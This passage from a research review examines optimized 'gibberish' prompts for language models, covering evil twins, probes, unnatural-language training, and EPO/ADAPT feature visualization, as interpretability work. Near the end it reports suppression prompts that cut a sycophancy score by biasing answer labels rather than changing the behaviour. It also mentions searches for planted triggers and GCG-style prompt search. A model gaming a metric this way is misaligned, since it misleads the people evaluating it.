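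They recorded which units became active in the feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that process each token's representation separately. A unit counted as active for a prompt if its value was above zero for more than 20% of the subjects inserted into it. The overlap between two prompts is

units active for both / units active for at least one

If two prompts each activate 100 units and share 40, their overlap is 40/160, or 25%. Average overlap was 33% to 66% between prompts of the same kind, but only 13% to 26% between prompts of different kinds, even when the prompts were for the same fact-retrieval task.

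In the larger model, overlap in activated units also predicted matching answers much less well when one of the two prompts came from AutoPrompt. The correlation between overlap and agreement was 0.60 for pairs of hand-written prompts and 0.13 for pairs of one hand-written and one AutoPrompt prompt. The model could apparently reach the same answer through rather different activity.

To find out what the distinctive units respond to, Kervadec and colleagues selected units that were often active for one kind of prompt and rarely for the others, then listed the Wikipedia tokens that activated them most. In the smaller model, these tokens included "why", "really" and "noticed" for hand-written prompts, and "iterator", "filename" and other programming terms for AutoPrompt. They tentatively concluded that only natural prompts use a genuinely linguistic circuit.

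That conclusion rests on very few units, since only four in each model met the criteria for AutoPrompt. In the larger model, their list also contained many more ordinary words, such as "early", "monitor" and "complex". The study doesn't include a comparison with other kinds of odd text, such as random tokens or a plain list of keywords, so the low overlap could simply reflect that a model processes garbled text differently from sentences, regardless of what makes the garbled text effective. Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the distinctive units contribute to the correct answers.

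Cherepanova and Zou did include random strings when they projected LLaMA2-7B's internal state at the last token of each prompt onto a two-dimensional map. Successful gibberish prompts, random strings and natural prompts formed separate clusters, so the search had found something other than noise. But the natural prompts seem to have shared one template, a request to repeat a given sentence, which would make them cluster even if the model processed gibberish and prose the same way.

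### Sparse probes and what happens when dimensions are zeroed

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of a text from a model's internal activations. In their 2025 paper, Melamed and colleagues used probes to tell optimized prompts from natural ones in 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters and in their children's-story model. The probes were sparse, so each could use only a few dimensions of the activations.

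They ran both kinds of prompt through a model and recorded the last token's activations at each layer. For every dimension, they subtracted the average over the optimized prompts from the average over the natural ones. They gave the dimensions with the largest differences to the probe, a logistic regression that outputs the probability that a prompt is optimized.

Here is a made-up layer with three dimensions.

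| Dimension | Average for natural prompts | Average for optimized prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 3 | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.9 |

A probe limited to one dimension would use dimension 2 and might classify a prompt as natural if its value on that dimension is above 0.8. A probe limited to two dimensions would also use dimension 3.

The real probes were highly accurate even with few dimensions. Kervadec and colleagues had found a similar result with classifiers tested on fact-retrieval tasks absent from their training data. On average, about 99.5% of the classifier's weights were zero, so a few units in each layer were enough.

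High accuracy doesn't show that the model uses these dimensions to respond to the gibberish. A person could also sort the prompts almost perfectly by noticing which ones are gibberish. The last tokens alone may be enough to distinguish the two kinds of prompt, since most of the natural prompts probably end with ordinary punctuation.

Melamed and colleagues also report a puzzling baseline result, in which probes did little better than chance at telling natural prompts from randomly generated ones. If the generated prompts were random strings of tokens, they should have been easy to recognize, as such strings were in Cherepanova and Zou's map.

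Melamed and colleagues therefore tested whether the dimensions affect the model's predictions. They set the most distinctive ones to zero at one layer, ran the rest of the model as usual, and compared its ten most likely next tokens with those of the intact model. If optimized prompts worked through a separate set of dimensions, zeroing those dimensions should have changed the predictions for optimized prompts far more than for natural ones.

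Zeroing the distinctive dimensions had a larger effect than zeroing random ones, but in most layers the effect was about the same for optimized prompts and the comparison prompts. Some models were more sensitive in the first and last layers. According to *Intriguing properties of language models*, a George Washington University group's summary of its work, the evidence does not support the idea that a simple subspace alone explains why optimized prompts work.

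The result doesn't rule out a more complicated mechanism. Gibberish might depend on combinations of dimensions spread over several layers, each with only a small difference in its average. Zeroing a dimension can also affect the two kinds of prompt unequally. In the made-up example, setting dimension 2 to zero changes its value by 1.5 for a typical natural prompt but by only 0.1 for a typical optimized one, so it could disrupt natural prompts more even if the model used that dimension for both.

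Melamed and colleagues also converted the last token's activations at each layer into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the final one, and measured how much these probabilities differed between each natural prompt and its twin. In models trained to follow instructions, the probabilities were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. Models without that training showed larger differences early on, but also converged late. Some convergence was inevitable because the search had selected the twins for similar outputs. The middle layers are more informative, though predictions read from them in this way can be unreliable.

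### What the readable parts leave unexplained

The readable tokens explain much of how an optimized prompt works. The last token usually leads into the output, and many of the keywords relate to the output's subject. The prunable tokens are there only because the prompt has a fixed length. Cherepanova and Zou found that each 20-token prompt contained an average of about two tokens from the target sentence, and that this number had no significant relation to whether the prompt worked, so the search does not just copy the output into the prompt.

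Some cues point to the source of the text instead, such as "wiki" in prompts for Wikipedia sentences. The sentences themselves never contained that word. Prompts for headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title". People could use these cues too, so they do not count as non-human features.

Fillers are harder to explain, because the model needs a token in a certain position but hundreds of unrelated ones work there. The filler may only keep its neighbours apart, since deleting it would join two tokens that the model might treat as a word or phrase. Or it may supply something general, such as the presence of a name or a number. Rakotonirina and colleagues suggest this second explanation, which fits the common surnames and digits among the substitutes. Neither explanation requires a pattern that people couldn't understand.

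The best place to look for a non-human feature may be among the tokens that the labellers considered unimportant. These had more substitutes than the important ones, but a median of only 35 out of 10,000 alternatives left the model's output unchanged. Four experts who could see that output had found no reason for these tokens to matter. Some of this sensitivity comes from requiring an identical continuation, since even a slight rewording counts as a change. Some may also come from quirks of Pythia-6.9B, because Rakotonirina and colleagues ran a separate search for each model and did not test the prompts on the others.

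## Training models on gibberish instructions

Ilyas and colleagues made their case about images by training a new classifier on changes that people couldn't see. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the closest text counterpart in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, rewriting 1,000 training instructions as gibberish. Models trained on the gibberish followed ordinary instructions about as well as models trained on readable versions. But the gibberish kept many of the original words, so the experiment is better evidence that models can read very noisy text than that they use patterns hidden from people.

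### A string that models can translate back

An evil twin has to produce the same replies as the original prompt. Duan and colleagues instead looked for a string that models could turn back into the original sentence. They call such strings "unnatural languages". Their search maximizes

Σ_M Σ_t ln P_M(S | x, t)

where S is the original sentence, x is the candidate string, M is a model and t is a task that asks for the original, such as translating x into natural language. The sums run over all the models and tasks.

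The search starts with the words of S in random order, with special characters such as exclamation marks inserted among them. It then works like GCG, except that it draws candidates from the gradients of all the models. Because the models split text into tokens differently, the program converts each candidate back to plain text before scoring it on every model.

Duan and colleagues searched with two small chat models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. Adding the logarithms of the two models' probabilities favours strings that work on both. Suppose candidate A leads Mistral to reproduce the sentence with probability 0.5 and Vicuna with probability 0.02, while for candidate B the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. The products are 0.01 for A and 0.02 for B, so the search keeps B, although a search on Mistral alone would have kept A.

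One of the sentences that Duan and colleagues rewrote was "The stock price of GoldMine Inc. increased by 20% last week." The gibberish version begins

`(alt+eqn={\\>; {};The\\,\\stock baaelkrie@nuier priceungeureau got sich last`

and continues

`'#GM;;heidisation Inc. weekestig %}20% durch'),png encrypt render "OK GoldMine.",preventDefault`

This string contains "stock", "last", "Inc.", "20%" and "GoldMine", as well as longer pieces that begin with "price" and "week". Only "of", "increased" and "by" are missing, so a person could guess most of the message, though not whether the price rose or fell. The National University of Singapore news item *How AI Models Learn to Read* (NUS Computing, 2025) nevertheless gives it as an example of strings with "no recognizable words".

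Some of the added tokens may act as instructions. This string contains "render" and "OK", and another published example contains "sentence", "grammar" and "Parse". The search rewards any tokens that make a model write out the original sentence, which could include hints that the string needs decoding.

The finished strings can often be translated back into the original. When Duan and colleagues asked for translations, the results matched the original word for word for 56% of the strings for invented facts and 66% of those for arithmetic problems.

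### Questions about gibberish

To test whether the strings were useful for anything besides translation, Duan and colleagues asked models questions about them in plain English. One set of questions covered 100 short facts that GPT-3.5 had made up about companies and people, so the models couldn't answer from memory. The other set was 100 fairly easy problems from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. For comparison, they also gave the models the shuffled words with special characters that the search had started from.

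| Model | Facts, natural | Facts, shuffled | Facts, optimized | Arithmetic, natural | Arithmetic, shuffled | Arithmetic, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (used in the search) | 89% | 55% | 93% | 85% | 20% | 42% |
| Vicuna-7B (used in the search) | 96% | 40% | 86% | 63% | 12% | 20% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99% | 29% | 63% | 58% | 18% | 50% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 35% | 65% | 97% | 21% | 41% |
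| Llama-3-70B | 97% | 73% | 93% | 100% | 38% | 75% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98% | 73% | 93% | 91% | 32% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 61% | 88% | 95% | 25% | 53% |
| Average of the five models not used in the search | 98% | 54% | 80% | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The optimized strings beat the shuffled words on every model and both tasks. The search used Mistral and Vicuna, but the strings also worked on five other models, so an accident of those two models' weights can't explain the result. On arithmetic, the five other models kept a larger share of their normal accuracy than Mistral and Vicuna did.

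The facts are an easy test, however. A typical question asks which company launched an initiative, and a model could answer by copying the only company name in the string. The question can also supply a word missing from the string, such as "increased". Arithmetic questions are harder to answer this way, because the model has to work out which number belongs to which object.

The prompt's layout also affects accuracy. When Duan and colleagues gave the string in one turn of a conversation and asked the question in the next, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on facts rose from 29% to 51% with shuffled words and from 63% to 84% with optimized strings. So some of its earlier errors were not due to missing information in the text. The optimized strings kept their average lead of 26 points over the shuffled words.

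Another control kept only the tokens that most affected a model's output, leaving a short, readable list of keywords. With 70% of the tokens kept, Llama-3-70B solved 24% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 75% for the gibberish. This comparison favors the gibberish. One problem asks for the total number of arms on seven five-armed starfish and a single seastar that has 14. The keyword version leaves out the 14, so the problem can't be solved, while the gibberish version contains all the numbers. A better control would keep every number and content word in the original order and delete everything else.

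Models don't seem to need chat training to read the strings. Duan and colleagues tested versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B without chat training, giving them eight worked examples in ordinary English. The models solved 38% and 42% of the gibberish problems, about half as many as they solved in natural language.

Models can also read badly damaged text that did not come from a search. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled the letters within every word of recent news sentences, which turned "Jon Rahm won" into "oJn amRh wno". GPT-4 corrected about 95% of the damage, measured by the character edits needed to restore the original. It also answered questions about the sentences more accurately when given the originals than when given random letters, and the scrambled versions preserved 87.8% of that gain. Most other models did much worse. Scrambling changes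 nearly all the tokens, so GPT-4 could not have relied on familiar ones. An ability like this would explain, without any hidden features, why gibberish strings transfer between competent models.

### How models might filter the noise

Duan and colleagues propose that models pick out the relevant words, ignore the rest and use the question to work out how the words fit together. To test the filtering, they deleted each token in turn and measured how far the model's internal state moved:

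importance of token i = ‖h(x) − h(x without token i)‖

Here h is the final layer's vector at the last position, and the bars denote the length of the difference. In the arithmetic strings, tokens that also appeared in the original problem tended to influence Llama-3-8B more than the added tokens did. This agrees with the earlier finding that optimized prompts contain a few keywords and many tokens that matter less.

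But filtering can't be the whole explanation. The shuffled control contains all the original words and little noise other than special characters. If models only extracted keywords, they should do at least as well with the control as with the optimized strings, but they do far worse. The search must have contributed something useful. It may have put some words back in order, since "The", "stock" and "price" appear in their original sequence in the GoldMine string. It may also have added hints for decoding the text, or found tokens whose effect people would not understand. Deleting all the added tokens while leaving the original words in their new positions would help separate these possibilities.

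The evidence that models rearrange the words is weaker. Duan and colleagues compared a model's internal state after the natural text with its state after the gibberish, and found that the two states became more similar as the words of the question were added. Some of this increase would happen anyway, because both inputs then end in the same words. They also converted the states of intermediate layers into tokens. For the keywords "a monthly $500 salary Ruiz receives", these tokens mostly repeat the scrambled order before reaching "receives a salary".

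The researchers also trained a probe on ordinary sentences to predict which words depend on which, then applied it to the gibberish. For one string, part of the resulting diagram resembled the original sentence's structure. They picked out that part themselves, so this is more an illustration than a test.

### A thousand gibberish instructions

For the training experiment, Duan and colleagues used LIMA, a set of about 1,000 carefully written instructions and answers. Many of the instructions were too long for the search, so they first used GPT-4 to shorten them. They then replaced each instruction with a gibberish version and left the answer in ordinary English. They trained three models on these pairs and three more on the shortened natural instructions.

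AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge which of two replies is better, with a correction for length. On this benchmark, models trained on gibberish instructions were compared with those trained on natural instructions, and a win rate of 50% means that the two are equally good. The gibberish-trained models had win rates of 49.78% for Llama-3-8B, 47.13% for Gemma-2-9B and 52.22% for Llama-3-70B.

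Two controls kept the same answers, but one replaced the instructions with random tokens and the other left them out. Duan and colleagues report that both did worse on AlpacaEval "by a large margin". The table gives the overall scores on MixEval, a set of questions with known answers, drawn from existing tests.

| Instructions used in training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
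| Natural | 55.7% | 60.5% | 76.0% |
| Gibberish | 54.7% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
| Empty | 51.6% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Random tokens | 49.9% | 52.6% | 62.7% |

Gibberish instructions closed about three-quarters of the gap between empty and natural instructions for Llama-3-8B, all of it for Gemma and nine-tenths of it for Llama-3-70B. But the gap was small for the two smaller models. On multiple-choice questions, Llama-3-8B scored higher with empty instructions (57.9%) than with natural ones (54.5%), and the controls fell behind only on questions with free-form answers.

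All three models did worse when trained with random tokens as instructions than with no instructions. One possible reason is that random tokens teach a model that the text before an answer is irrelevant to the answer, which an empty instruction doesn't do because it has no text to disregard.

### Learning from the answers alone

The strong results with empty instructions have a precedent. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on LIMA's answers without the instructions and compared them with models trained on both. On AlpacaEval, the answer-only Llama-2-7B beat the model trained on both 43.3% of the time, while the untuned model did so 2.4% of the time. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%. A model trained on gibberish instructions could therefore come close to 50% without learning much from the gibberish.

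Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a model already links instructions to suitable answers before this training, but gives all such answers too low a probability to produce them. They tested this by checking how often

P(answer | instruction) > P(other answer | instruction)

where the other answer belongs to a randomly chosen instruction. The inequality held 80.4% of the time for the original Llama-2-7B and 77.4% of the time for the version trained on instructions. The original model was at least as good at matching answers to instructions, even though it rarely wrote a good answer itself. Training on answers alone could then work by making answers in general more likely.

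Training on answers unsuited to general instructions can still help a model follow them. After training only to write poems from their titles, Llama-2-7B won 22.9% of its comparisons on general instructions. Training on chess games didn't help, and the model won only 2.1%. Hewitt and colleagues also got a win rate of 24.4% without further training, by adjusting the model's output with three hand-written rules. These made it more likely to stop as the reply got longer, discouraged repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words. Llama-2 may have seen instruction data during its original training, but OLMo's developers had not deliberately included any.

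So the models that Duan and colleagues trained had little need to learn from gibberish how to follow instructions. They probably outperformed the empty control because, in some pairs, the answer still visibly belonged to the instruction. To find out whether the search contributed to this advantage, the researchers would have to train models on the shuffled words, which they used as a control for question answering but not for training.

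Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, came closer to such a test, though they damaged the instructions much less. They trained models on about 123,000 examples after deleting, replacing, inserting, shuffling or misspelling words, usually a quarter of the words in an instruction. Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.0% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, when all its training instructions were damaged and 65.8% when none were. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, it scored 66.2% with all instructions damaged and 63.0% with none damaged.

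These tests may be too insensitive to show whether clean instructions matter. Without any instruction training, the same model scored 65.8% on MMLU and 64.5% on BIG-Bench Hard. If the training hardly changes a score, damage to the training data won't change it much either. MixEval may have the same weakness, since many of its questions test knowledge a model would have acquired before instruction training. Duan and colleagues don't give MixEval scores for their models before that training, so we can't tell how much they learned from any of the four kinds of instruction.

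Another experiment by Duan and colleagues is harder to explain by the answers alone. They trained four models on arithmetic problems and tested them on 654 gibberish problems. Average accuracy was 31.8% after training on gibberish problems, 20.6% after natural ones, 14.5% after empty ones and 11.9% after random tokens. They conclude that the gibberish contains "generalizable unnatural patterns". It does seem to have regularities that a model can learn. But the same search produced the training and test strings, so the models may have learned to ignore the irrelevant text it usually produces, such as code fragments and stray brackets. Testing them on gibberish from a different search would show whether they had learned anything more general.

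### The missing conflict between words and answers

The readable words in the gibberish instructions point to the right answer, whereas the visible content in the harsher version of the image experiment pointed to the wrong label. A closer equivalent would keep the words of one request readable, add tokens that make models respond to a different request, and use the answer to that second request as the training target. If the trained model then did well on ordinary instructions, and better than a model trained on answers alone, the readable words could not explain the result.

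Another difference is that the image classifier was trained from scratch, while Duan and colleagues started with models already trained on enormous amounts of ordinary text. Those models could interpret many of the strings before any further training.

Duan and colleagues tried to remove the readable clues by barring the original tokens from the search and starting it without any natural words, but the results were "significantly sub-optimal". They don't give numbers, and they suspect that a better search could find less natural strings that work well. That is possible, since GCG often misses good prompts. Still, the experiment worked badly in the version most relevant to non-human features.

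Even a successful search of this kind could replace the barred words with synonyms or translations, as some evil twins do. The researchers would therefore also need to ask people what the strings mean. They could start by giving people the existing strings and the same questions the models were given. Someone who saw the GoldMine string and was asked which company's stock rose by 20% would probably answer correctly.

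## Searching for text that activates one internal feature

A prompt search can maximize the activation of one chosen internal feature, and the text it finds is evidence of what that feature responds to. Researchers call this method feature visualization and first developed it for images. When a search instead looks for a prompt that produces a certain output, researchers have to work out afterwards which features the model used.

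In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) used gradients to turn random noise into an image that strongly activated a chosen neuron. Without further constraints, this produced images full of fine, meaningless patterns, which they consider closely related to adversarial examples. They had to favour smoother or more natural images to get recognizable pictures. Even then, a single picture could mislead. One neuron seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads, but deliberately varied pictures showed that it responded mostly to fur texture. Searches for text can also produce meaningless results, or a single result that misleads.

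### Neurons and latents

Single neurons in a language model are awkward targets because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the model's activations into more specific parts. It learns a long list of directions, called latents, and uses only a few of them to describe any one activation vector x. In the simplest version, the activation of latent i is

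aᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where training sets the vector wᵢ and the number bᵢ. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up an output direction for each latent, multiplied by its activation. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalizes the use of many latents at once. Ideally, each latent ends up matching one concept.

For example, suppose x has two dimensions and a latent has w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. A text that leads to x = (1.2, 0.4) gives the latent an activation of 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5. A text that leads to x = (0.3, 0.9) gives −0.8, which becomes zero. The search looks for text that maximizes the activation.

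Researchers usually interpret a latent by running the model on a large corpus and reading the passages that activate it most. One pass covers thousands of latents, and the passages are real text. But the corpus may not contain the text that would activate the latent most strongly. When two things tend to occur together, such as a topic and a language, it can also be hard to tell from the passages which one activates the latent. A search can produce text that has one without the other, but it needs a new run for every latent. In *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization*, Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024) report that each run took about five minutes, and they recommend search for studying individual latents rather than cataloguing many. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues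 (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description, a newer method that doesn't search for inputs.

### Trading activation against fluency

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, introduced evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO), which adds a fluency penalty to GCG. EPO looks for the prompt t that maximizes

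f(t) − λ · H(t)

Here f(t) is the activation, or any other score the researchers want to raise. H(t) is the prompt's cross-entropy, which is the model's average loss per token when it predicts the prompt. It is low for fluent text, and λ sets how much weight fluency gets.

The best λ differs between features, so EPO uses eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10, and keeps one prompt for each. At every step, it makes 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token changed, then pools all 256 and picks the best one for each λ. The resulting prompts range from fluent text with a low score to gibberish with a high one.

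Thompson and colleagues first tried EPO on an output, searching for 12-token prompts that would make Pythia-12B predict "dog" as the next token. They scored each prompt by how far the logit for "dog" exceeded the highest logit of any other token. Logits are the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. They rejected prompts containing "dog" because the search otherwise often repeated the word. The table shows three of the resulting prompts, with the objective calculated for three values of λ.

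| Prompt | Lead of "dog" | Cross-entropy | Objective, λ = 0.1 | Objective, λ = 1 | Objective, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your | 0.97 | 4.51 | 0.52 | −3.54 | −44.1 |
| canine not running is shown by 1. >The | 3.24 | 5.34 | 2.71 | −2.10 | −50.1 |
| canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The | 4.57 | 8.81 | 3.69 | −4.24 | −83.6 |

Of these three prompts, the third is best when λ is 0.1, the second when λ is 1, and the first when λ is 10. Ordinary passages of this length have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so the first two prompts are unusual but within the normal range, while the third is far outside it. All three contain a word that a person would connect with dogs ("animaux" is French for "animals").

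### A neuron that responds to "example"

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on one neuron in Pythia-12B. Nearly all the prompts that raised its activation above 5 contained a phrase that introduces an example.

| Part of the prompt that seems to matter | Cross-entropy of the whole prompt | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| so for example | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| ie example, if | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| Exsample | 3.89 | 5.04 |
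| example f.ie. | 8.02 | 7.43 |
| ejemplo (Spanish for "example") | 9.66 | 7.64 |
| example, (after a string of gibberish) | 8.16 | 10.16 |

The neuron also responded to "exmaple", a misspelling that researchers would need a large corpus to find. Thompson and colleagues suggest that it responds to several phrases, and more strongly when more than one is present, which would explain combinations such as "ie example, if". People would rarely write these combinations but can easily understand the parts, so a strange prompt can come from combining ordinary cues, without any non-human feature.

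At a cross-entropy of about 4, the search reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than those of the strongest examples from 500 million tokens of text. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that much of what it revealed about the neuron would also have been visible in the corpus. Below an activation of 5, the neuron responded to many unrelated prompts, so the strongest examples describe only part of its behaviour. For another neuron, even the strongest prompts had no clear theme.

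The search's advantage also depends on allowing odd text. Thompson and colleagues chose random directions in the model's activations and compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens. Without a fluency limit, EPO found higher values. When they allowed only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the corpus scan did slightly better.

### Stronger activation and better descriptions

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with three tasks: activating latents, editing stories and recovering planted triggers. The first task uses 205 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. These latents differ in whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages, how often they are active, and how many different words activate them.

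Graham and colleagues tested EPO and two extensions that can change several tokens at once. EPO-Assist uses GPT-4o to generate more natural versions of the current prompts every 50 steps. EPO-Inpainting uses a model that fills gaps in text to rewrite the prompt every 15 steps, keeping the quarter of tokens with the highest activations and some others chosen at random.

They compared these methods with the corpus examples that activated each latent most strongly, and with text written by GPT-4o, which had seen those examples and an automatically generated description of the latent. Each cell below shows how often the method in the row activated a latent more strongly than the method in the column.

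| Method | Against GPT-4o | Against corpus examples |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | 97.3% | 95.1% |
| EPO-Assist | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| GCG | 82.1% | 68.8% |

These figures seem to cover only the 102 Gemma latents, since the paper's appendix gives nearly identical figures for those latents alone. They also count only text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a range Graham and colleagues chose to match human writing. That range is generous, since a typical token at a cross-entropy of 9 has a probability of about 1 in 8,000, and anything much above 6 is abnormal by Thompson and colleagues' standard for short passages.

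The comparison also favours the search because it optimizes the score that decides the winner, while GPT-4o's instructions include no scores for its own attempts. When Graham and colleagues optimized and scored the average activation over the whole text instead of the peak, EPO's win rate fell to 75.5% against GPT-4o and 67.3% against corpus examples. EPO-Inpainting only tied with the corpus examples.

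A better use of the search may be to correct a wrong description. GPT-4o wrote unsuitable text for one latent because its description on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues latents, was misleading. The search showed that the latent mostly responds to the number "1". The corpus examples for another latent suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but the search found prompts that activated it more strongly by mentioning famous people from the past. Similarly, Shabalin and colleagues had thought that a latent was about prohibition, but the prompts from their search were more about meetings.

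These cases show that a corpus can make a latent seem narrower or broader than it is. They are selected examples, though, and Graham and colleagues do not report how often the search improved a description. To measure that, they could write one description from corpus examples and another from optimized prompts, then test which better predicts the latent's activation on new text.

### The wrong kind of rash

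In the story task, a method can rewrite one sentence to make a chosen word more likely later in the story. One story is about a politician's healthcare plan, which experts "found to be" either "rash" or "sound". The aim is to make "rash" more likely, presumably by making the plan seem hasty. EPO wrote:

"Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache."

Shingles is a disease that causes a skin rash. The search's objective specified only the word, so the search made that word more likely by using the wrong meaning. In another story, it added "however" to the end of a sentence about new locks and an alarm, which made "vulnerable" more likely than "secure".

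Graham and colleagues checked 20 stories for shortcuts like these. EPO inserted the target word in eight, used a second meaning in one and reversed an implication with a conjunction in one. EPO-Assist inserted the word in two and used neither of the other shortcuts. GPT-4o, which was given the target word, beat EPO on 87.5% of all the stories and EPO-Assist on 83.3%. A search therefore has little advantage when the task can be explained in words.

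Whether a shortcut is informative depends on what the researchers want to know. If they want to know what a latent responds to, any text that reliably activates it is relevant. For example, if a latent supposedly about hasty decisions also responds to "shingles", it probably tracks the word "rash" more than the idea, and its description should change. In the story task, researchers learn almost nothing from inserting the target word, since language models are known to repeat words from their context. The "shingles" sentence is more interesting because it suggests that a medical association can affect the prediction even though a skin rash makes no sense in "found it to be rash".

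Researchers could then put "shingles" in an otherwise normal sentence and measure the probability of "rash" again. If the effect remained, it would be a real weakness of the model that could also affect ordinary text. They could also measure the probability of "reckless", which has only the intended meaning. If "reckless" became more likely too, the medical sense of "rash" could not be the whole explanation.

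### Why searches get stuck

A search that changes one token at a time can get stuck at a local optimum, where no single change improves the prompt even though a better prompt exists. Thompson and colleagues give the example of an important word made of two tokens. Adding either half alone makes the prompt less fluent and may not raise the activation, so the search may never reach the full word. Some latents respond to only one token in the whole vocabulary, and the search may get little guidance until it tries that token. In the 60 runs on the "example" neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 depending on the random start.

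Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT to find a better starting point. It begins with a beam search, which extends short prompts with tokens the model assigns high probability, keeps the prompts that activate the latent most, and repeats. ADAPT measures the activation at the last token. If a latent activated only on "foo", a search that could only add tokens at the end would produce "foo foo foo" and never improve the text before it. ADAPT therefore also inserts tokens in the middle.

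ADAPT keeps three groups of prompts separate so that variants of one early success do not replace all the others. It then improves the prompts by swapping one token at a time, switching at random between replacements shortlisted using the gradient and replacements drawn from the model's next-token predictions. The predictions help because the gradient misses many useful tokens, as Cardoso and colleagues found when they checked 50 latents.

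One study compared ADAPT with GCG, EPO and BEAST (a gradient-free beam search) on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Each cell in the table shows how often the row's method reached a higher activation than the column's.

| Method | Against ADAPT | Against GCG | Against EPO | Against BEAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | – | 70.4% | 78.6% | 84.0% |
| GCG | 29.6% | – | 63.2% | 56.4% |
| EPO | 21.4% | 36.8% | – | 49.8% |
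| BEAST | 12.8% | 43.6% | 50.2% | – |

GCG did better than BEAST in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones. In every layer, ADAPT on average matched or beat the other three methods. Part of its advantage probably comes from starting with plausible text. In a separate test on difficult latents, starting GCG from a prompt written by the model worked better than starting it from random tokens in 62% of cases.

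GCG beats EPO in this table, whereas EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of latents in ContextBench. One reason is that Graham and colleagues excluded text outside their fluency range, which ruled out most of GCG's prompts, while Cardoso and colleagues compared activations regardless of fluency. Cardoso and colleagues also ran GCG on six independent prompts and took the best, while EPO's population tends to converge on variants of one prompt. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how the methods are compared.

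### What makes the prompts readable

Cardoso and colleagues also tested whether a fluency penalty keeps the search away from dead ends and makes the prompts easier to interpret. When they added increasingly strong penalties to GCG, the activations got lower. To test interpretability, they asked three raters, one of them an author, to score prompts for 60 latents. For each latent, the raters saw an explanation and the corpus examples that activated it most strongly. They gave a 1 if they saw no pattern in the prompt and a 5 if the pattern was obvious and matched the examples.

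The penalty made no significant difference to the ratings, but ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than GCG's. For GCG, ratings rose with activation (correlation 0.645), and prompts that activated a latent more than any corpus example were overwhelmingly interpretable, although nothing in the search favoured readable text. Much of the gibberish in weaker prompts may therefore mean that the search has not yet found the pattern. In the image experiments, by contrast, unconstrained searches produced mostly noise.

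The result is evidence against the idea that strong activation usually comes from patterns people cannot understand. But the raters compared each prompt with an explanation that a person had already written. If a latent responded to both an ordinary topic and a pattern that people miss, a prompt using only that pattern would get a low rating, just as a failed search would. Researchers looking for non-human features would examine the prompts with high activations and low ratings.

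Some prompts that an auditor might dismiss as noise make sense once the target is known. Cardoso and colleagues searched for text that would activate two latents at once, one for Marvel superhero films and one for magnets. They found "times aanki Stark magnet first unveiled as the", in which "Stark" is the surname of the Marvel hero Iron Man.

A fluency penalty can also introduce oddities. Shabalin and colleagues found that their prompts often began with fragments such as "increa" and "maneu", which had nothing to do with the latent. These fragments satisfied the penalty because the model gave them a high probability at the very start of a text. The researchers solved this by placing the model's usual chat formatting before the prompt.

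### Prompts that suppress a trait

Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, used EPO to push a model away from unwanted traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's opinion even when it is wrong. They computed a direction for each trait by subtracting the average activations for examples without the trait from the average for examples with it. They then searched for eight-token prompts that moved the model's activations in the opposite direction. A second version built the direction from 20 latents.

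Without a prompt, Llama 3.1 8B preferred the sycophantic answer on 72.5% of questions. Both versions reduced this to about 50%. Most of the prompts were incoherent. One prompt for Llama that could pass for English, "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher,", has no obvious connection with honesty.

Some of the prompts lowered the sycophancy score without making the model any less sycophantic. The sycophantic answer was often labeled "(A)", and the search found prompts containing "b", which made the model more likely to choose "(B)". Random answers would also score 50%, so a score of 50% is not evidence that the model judged each question on its merits. Assigning the labels at random and reporting how many answers were correct would test for both problems.

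Starting the search from a readable sentence produced more readable prompts. The table shows three of them, apparently for the sycophancy questions, where lower scores are better.

| Starting prompt | Score | Optimized prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I will provide an objective and unbiased evaluation. | 72.30% | 000 I will provide an accurate and detailed | 54.22% |
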